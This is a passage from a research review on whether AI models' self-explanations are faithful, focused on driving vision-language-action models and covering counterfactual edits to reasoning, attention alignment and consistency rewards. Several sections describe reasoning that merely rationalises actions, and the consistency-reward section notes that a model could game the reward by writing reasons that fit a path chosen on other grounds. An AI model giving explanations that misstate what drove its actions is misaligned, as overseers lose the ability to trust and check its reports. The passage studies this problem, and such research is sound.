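Mayne and colleagues argue for self-explanations, which helped other models predict the explaining model's answers to similar questions. That gain alone does not show that the explanations contain information about the model, because any sensible explanation of the same answer might help an observer just as much.

To check this, they replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the original model's internal state, so its explanation was a rationalisation.

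| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the model's own explanation helped the observer more than another model's did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small, since the other model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the same gain. Most of what helped the observer was therefore available without access to the model that made the decision.

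They also measured how stable models' answers are, which the film results leave uncertain. They ran two models repeatedly and used how often the answers varied to estimate the largest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. This limit was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for the largest Gemma 3 model, while the measured gains were about 35% for both. Random variation therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

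These results are compatible with those of Javadov and colleagues, because an explanation can improve an observer's predictions on average while the model still fails to foresee most changes in its own answers. Mayne and colleagues also made smaller changes to the input, altering at most two details of a case, whereas Javadov and colleagues added or removed an entire input. The main results of Mayne and colleagues come from tables of facts about patients, employees and others, rewritten as text. Even there, the average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes, so it is hard to predict the gain when a model explains an answer about a photograph.

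## Driving: reasons given for a car's movements

Most of the models discussed so far output a label or a short answer. A driving model outputs a movement, such as braking or a path through a junction, so the reason it gives can also fail by describing a movement the car doesn't make. Researchers can measure this mismatch in metres without looking inside the model. Removing the mismatch does not make the reason faithful, because a reason can fit the movement without having influenced it.

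### Aligning two attention maps

Kim and colleagues built an early system that gives reasons for a car's movements in 2018. Its controller takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera and the car's recent motion, and predicts how the car should accelerate and change course. It divides the view into 240 regions and gives each an attention weight. After training the controller, the researchers froze it and trained a text generator to write what the car was doing and why, such as "the car slows down" and "because the light is red".

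The generator receives the controller's predicted movement, so it knows what it has to justify. To tie the reason to what the controller attended to, Kim and colleagues tried two kinds of alignment. With strong alignment, the generator has no attention map of its own and uses the controller's. With weak alignment, it has its own map, and training penalises the divergence between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\big(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i}\big)$$

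Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight for region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the generator's, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in CAuSE.

Suppose the view has three regions, and the controller gives attention weights of 0.7 to the car ahead, 0.2 to a traffic light and 0.1 to the pavement. A generator with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 attends mainly to the light, and the divergence is 0.63. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.03. The penalty therefore discourages the generator from writing about the light when the controller was attending to the car.

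For comparison, they trained a version without alignment, which they call a rationalisation. It still receives the controller's image features, so it has more access to the controller than a pure rationalisation would.

### What the text scores measure

The training data came from a new dataset, BDD-X, with 6,984 videos and over 77 hours of driving. Annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why for more than 26,000 actions.

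| Version | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Explanations that most judges rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| no alignment | 6.5 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| strong alignment | 7.1 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| weak alignment | 7.3 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D both measure overlap with the annotators' sentences. The judges rated 250 explanations from each version, so weak alignment beat no alignment by only five. Alignment may not be the only cause of the gains in overlap, because both aligned versions in the table used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on a few regions, and the unaligned version did not. Without that training, CIDEr-D was 62.0 with no alignment, 62.2 with strong alignment and 64.2 with weak alignment.

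None of these figures measures faithfulness. The annotators watched people drive, but they didn't know what the drivers were thinking and knew nothing about the controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference reasons are themselves rationalisations, and describe the improvement as a gain in plausibility.

A reason can also score well even if it draws little on the road scene, because knowing that the car stopped, for example, is enough to guess a fairly typical reason for stopping. When two annotators described an action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 for similarity on CIDEr. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137.

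The judges rated strong alignment lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be, which confuses the generator. The low ratings might even reflect greater faithfulness, because a controller might well depend on checking for a stop sign even when there isn't one, though a driving instructor would not mention it.

Alignment also links the reason only to a region of the image. If both attention maps highlight the car ahead, the generator may write that the car is moving slowly even though the controller responded to its brake lights. Kim and colleagues also note that attended regions don't necessarily affect the controller's output. They left a filter to remove regions that have no effect for future work.

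### Models that write the reason before the path

Newer driving systems often use a single vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path as a series of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. *VLADriveBench* (2026) examines whether this reasoning informs the model's actions or merely accompanies them.

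In an earlier study, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. This shows that a model can learn to drive without written reasoning, but not whether a model that does write reasons depends on their content.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published in October, therefore edited the reasoning of four finished models. The models connect text and path in different ways:

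- **AutoVLA** writes structured reasoning and then generates the path in the same sequence, as a series of action tokens.
- **Alpamayo-R1** and **Alpamayo-1.5** write a single sentence, and a separate diffusion planner draws on the language model's internal state. Alpamayo-1.5 had additional training by reinforcement learning.
- **ORION** answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal summary instead of the text.

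The researchers kept the camera images the same and changed the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with filler, had a language model rewrite the decision, negated the decision with a fixed template, or inserted a decision from another scene. One rewrite changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and moved the stopped truck to the other side.

### Subtracting the paraphrase and scaling by the cameras

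A model might respond to any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. Let $D(a,a')$ be the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, and let $a_{\text{self}}$ be the path that follows the model's own reasoning. The effect of edit $T$ in scene $s$ is

$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

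If a rewrite moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the rewrite's effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. To compare models, they divided the average effect by the distance the path moved when they blanked the cameras. If blanking moves the path by 3 metres, an average effect of 0.6 metres is 20% of that distance.

The table gives the results on this scale, calculated from the published distances. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

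| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

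AutoVLA needs some text, but what the text says has much less effect. ORION shows a similar pattern, and rewriting its decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of content, with effects 14% to 19% as large as the camera effect. Deleting its reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because the planner can recover the same decision from the images. The reasoning would then be unnecessary for the path, even though false reasoning can alter the path.

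Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The comparison between edits supports this well for AutoVLA and ORION, because the camera scale is the same for every edit to a given model. The percentages are harder to interpret in absolute terms, because blanking the cameras removes the road. The path can then go almost anywhere, and no sensible change to a reason should have such a large effect.

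A better reference would be the path that the edited reason calls for. In Alpamayo-1.5, the rewrite moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That could be adequate if the text changed from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but it would be far too small if the text changed from keeping speed to slowing down. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared is, after three seconds, 9 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. Its average shortfall over the six half-second points is 3.8 metres. The reported averages combine both kinds of edit.

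The measure also ignores direction. If the new reason is to move right and the car moves half a metre left, that counts as much as moving half a metre right. Subtracting the shift caused by a paraphrase doesn't solve this, because it compares only distances. If a paraphrase shifts the path 0.4 metres left and a rewrite shifts it 0.4 metres right, the measured effect is zero.

### Whether the car goes the way it says

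In another test, Manalu and colleagues left the reasoning unedited and checked whether the path ended on the side stated in the text. They included only scenes where the text described a move to the left or right.

| Model and dataset | Stated and actual side agree | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
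| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its text, even though changing the text hardly changes the path. One explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could lead separately to a sentence about turning left and to a path that turns left, so the two would match without the sentence guiding the car.

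The two Alpamayo models do no better than chance, which is surprising for Alpamayo-1.5 given its response to edited text. The dataset alone probably doesn't explain this, because AutoVLA also did well on PhysicalAI-AV, though on a different set of scenes.

How the test identifies direction may explain more. It checks which side the path ends on, which depends on the curve of the road and the stated manoeuvre. Suppose the lane bends so that a car staying in it ends up 4 metres to the left. If the model writes "nudge right" to avoid a parked car and moves half a metre right within the lane, it still ends up 3.5 metres to the left, and the test counts a contradiction. Alpamayo's published examples are small nudges of this kind, whereas the 7-metre gap for AutoVLA suggests full turns. Measuring the car's position relative to the centre of the lane would remove most of the problem.

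A language model, Qwen3.5, classified each text as stating left, right or straight. Any random errors it made would pull the agreement towards 50%. It evidently classified AutoVLA's text well enough for agreement to reach 93%, but it might do worse on Alpamayo's shorter sentences, which can name both the car's direction and the obstacle's side. Alpamayo's 46% agreement therefore shows that its stated direction poorly predicts the endpoint, but not that the car made the wrong manoeuvre in 84 scenes.

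### Removing the object that the reason names

To test input grounding, Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and frame where it appeared. They chose an editing method that also removes shadows and reflections, which could still reveal the object. Five annotators gave its edits an average of 4.6 out of 5 for realism and accuracy. The researchers discarded any case in which the object remained identifiable, then reran AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models.

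In the cases examined, the new reasoning no longer cited the missing object. This is better than the result for the audio model that kept describing sounds in a silent recording. But a rationalisation would also pass this test, even if the object had no influence on the car's original path.

The path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

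### Knowing what matters on the road

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), published a month before that study, tests whether driving models can identify which objects matter. It sorts the visible objects in 850 scenes into three groups. An active object affects the car now, so removing it would change how the car moves. A dormant object could soon affect the car, like a pedestrian beside a crossing. A distractor is irrelevant, like a parked car well away from the route. The benchmark uses these labels to produce 7,285 questions about causes and 1,000 reference paths for altered versions of the scenes.

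The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. The ten driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate on active objects than on distractors. Chembu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to treat conspicuous objects as causes. A driving model might therefore cite an irrelevant object as a reason because it stands out.

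Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned paths (−0.1). Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. The result only weakly supports this, because with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing different models also cannot show whether one model's path depends on the reasons it gives. A model with a poor planner could follow its reasoning faithfully and still produce bad paths.

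In another test, the models received a description in words of a change, such as a green light turning red, while the cameras still showed the original scene. ORION gave nearly the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive did so in 89.0%. The description had little effect, but that may be the right response when the evidence contradicts the words, as with the audio models that ignored false descriptions of a recording.

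Chembu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that of Manalu and colleagues, and the results conflict. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop and left and right turns. The model's planned path did not visibly change, even after they hid the camera images and the car's past motion. Another driving model, OpenREAD, began to follow the inserted reasons only when it had no view of the road.

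The finding for Alpamayo-1.5 comes from a single scene, which the researchers assessed by looking at the plotted paths. Manalu and colleagues have stronger evidence for some effect because they used up to 349 events with three random seeds and checked their method by reinserting the model's own text. Both results could be right if a few scenes produce large changes and most produce none, which an average would hide.

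### Rewarding consistency

One proposed remedy is to reward a model during training when its reasoning and its path agree. In July 2026, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argued that a check on the final action alone is too weak, because the earlier steps could still contradict the scene or one another. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a path. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge five pairs:

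- the camera images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

If $c(u,v)$ is the critic's probability that two parts are consistent, and $a^\star$ is the path that a human driver took, training maximises

$$-D(a,a^\star)+\sum_{(u,v)}\lambda_{u,v}\log c(u,v)$$

The weights $\lambda_{u,v}$ set how much each pair counts. With every weight at 1, five probabilities of 0.9 add −0.53 to the reward. If the planner writes that it will brake and then speeds up, the probabilities for the two pairs that include the path might fall to 0.1, which would lower the sum to −4.92.

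The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from German roads, after training on American ones.

| Training | Average distance from the driver's path | Justification fits path | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 6.12 m | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 m | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 71.1% | 61.4% |

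The consistency reward worked as intended but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training examples and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini tends to judge. Its judgements matched those of most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair, in a check of 100 examples.

Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness under their definition but does not guarantee it. A model can earn the reward by changing its path to suit its reasons, or by choosing the path from the images and learning to write reasons that suit it. The critic cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives only the finished text and path. In the second case, the model would be rationalising, even though it produces the text before the path.

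They also trained a comparison model with a reward based on swapping its reasoning for other stored reasoning, which comes closer to testing whether the output depends on the reasoning. All five pairs were consistent in only 43.9% of its responses. This score measures only whether the reasoning and the path match, so the reward may still have made the path depend on the reasoning. Applying the edits used by Manalu and colleagues to both models would show which one relies more on its text.

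The most relevant result comes from 66 scenes to which Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The consistency-trained planner responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

The consistency-trained planner's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, therefore, the path responded appropriately but the reasoning did not. The images apparently still influenced the path in a way the reasoning did not report, which the reward could not rule out.

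Chembu and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5's training also included a reward for consistency between reasoning and action. They suspect that this reward harmed the model's understanding of causes, since Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of their questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for the general-purpose model it builds on. They propose that the reward favours explanations of ordinary driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations. This is a hypothesis based on three models whose training differed in several ways.

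### Making the decision a commitment

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, November 2026) trained a planner to follow the stated decision instead of rewarding agreement between decision and path. It started from MindDrive, in which a decision token selects one of seven candidate paths. On 86% of frames, all seven paths amounted to the same speed decision. MindDrive's stated decision differed from its planned path on 83.5% of frames.

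Part of that figure may come from the researchers counting MindDrive's decision to "maintain slow speed" as keeping the current speed, although a fast-moving car would have to brake first. When they asked only whether the car should yield, the mismatch was 19.8%. Even then, MindDrive's statements and paths agreed only slightly more often than two unrelated outputs would.

Commit2Drive outputs one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) with a target, such as slowing to 4 metres per second. A fixed rule can determine the decision from any path. For example, the decision is "slow" if, after three seconds, the car is still moving but is more than 1 metre per second slower than at the start.

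Ordinary recordings cannot teach a planner to obey such a decision. Each scene comes with one decision and one path, so the planner can learn the path from the images and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore created additional paths for each scene, keeping the original route but changing the speed, and removed those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then had to produce a different path for each decision $k$ from the same images. The main part of its training loss was

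$$\lambda_p\lVert a_k-\bar a_k\rVert_1+\big[m-\rho_k(a_k)\big]_+ +\lvert\Theta(a_k)-\theta_k\rvert$$

The first term compares the planner's path $a_k$ with the prepared path $\bar a_k$. The second uses $\rho_k$, which measures by how much the path satisfies the rule for decision $k$, and is zero once $\rho_k$ reaches the margin $m$. The third compares the target the path reaches, $\Theta(a_k)$, with the stated target $\theta_k$.

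After this training, the stated decision did not match the planned path on only 1.8% of frames in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the decision with each of the alternatives while keeping the images the same. The path followed the replacement decision at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Without the additional paths in the training data, the planned path followed every possible decision on only 32% of frames.

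This is much stronger evidence than agreement, because the intervention shows that the decision controls the planned speed. It also avoids the problem with camera blanking, because it measures whether the path follows the new decision. SimLingo, another driving model, shows why the test has to use the model's own statement. It followed explicit outside instructions to stop, slow down or speed up in at least 94% of cases, but when researchers changed its own commentary, its path followed that commentary only 32% of the time.

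The car's actual movement still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. The system makes a new plan at every step, so it can state "accelerate", plan to accelerate, and replace the plan before the car has done so. A passenger who heard each decision would often get a poor description of how the car moved over the next few seconds. On the same ten routes, the mismatch was 80.2% for MindDrive and 19.4% for SimLingo, even though SimLingo's statements agreed with its immediate plans much less often than Commit2Drive's did.

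Commit2Drive makes the planner follow the language model's decision, but this doesn't show why the model made that decision. The planner carries out "slow to 4 metres per second" whether the decision resulted from a red light, a pedestrian or a pattern learned from the training data. In some situations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's decision with one from a simple traffic rule, and the same planner carried it out without retraining.

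Before it decides, the system's language model receives short statements from the car's detectors, such as whether a red light applies to its lane. If a red light does apply, a built-in rule forbids keeping speed or accelerating. To test the reason "slowing because the light is red", someone could change the light to green in the camera images, leave the rest of the scene alone, and record both the decision and the path. If the decision changed from "slow" to "keep" and the path changed with it, the red light would have been a reason for slowing. If the car still slowed, the red light and something else, such as a queue of traffic, might each have been enough to slow it, and the tester would have to remove the other cause as well.
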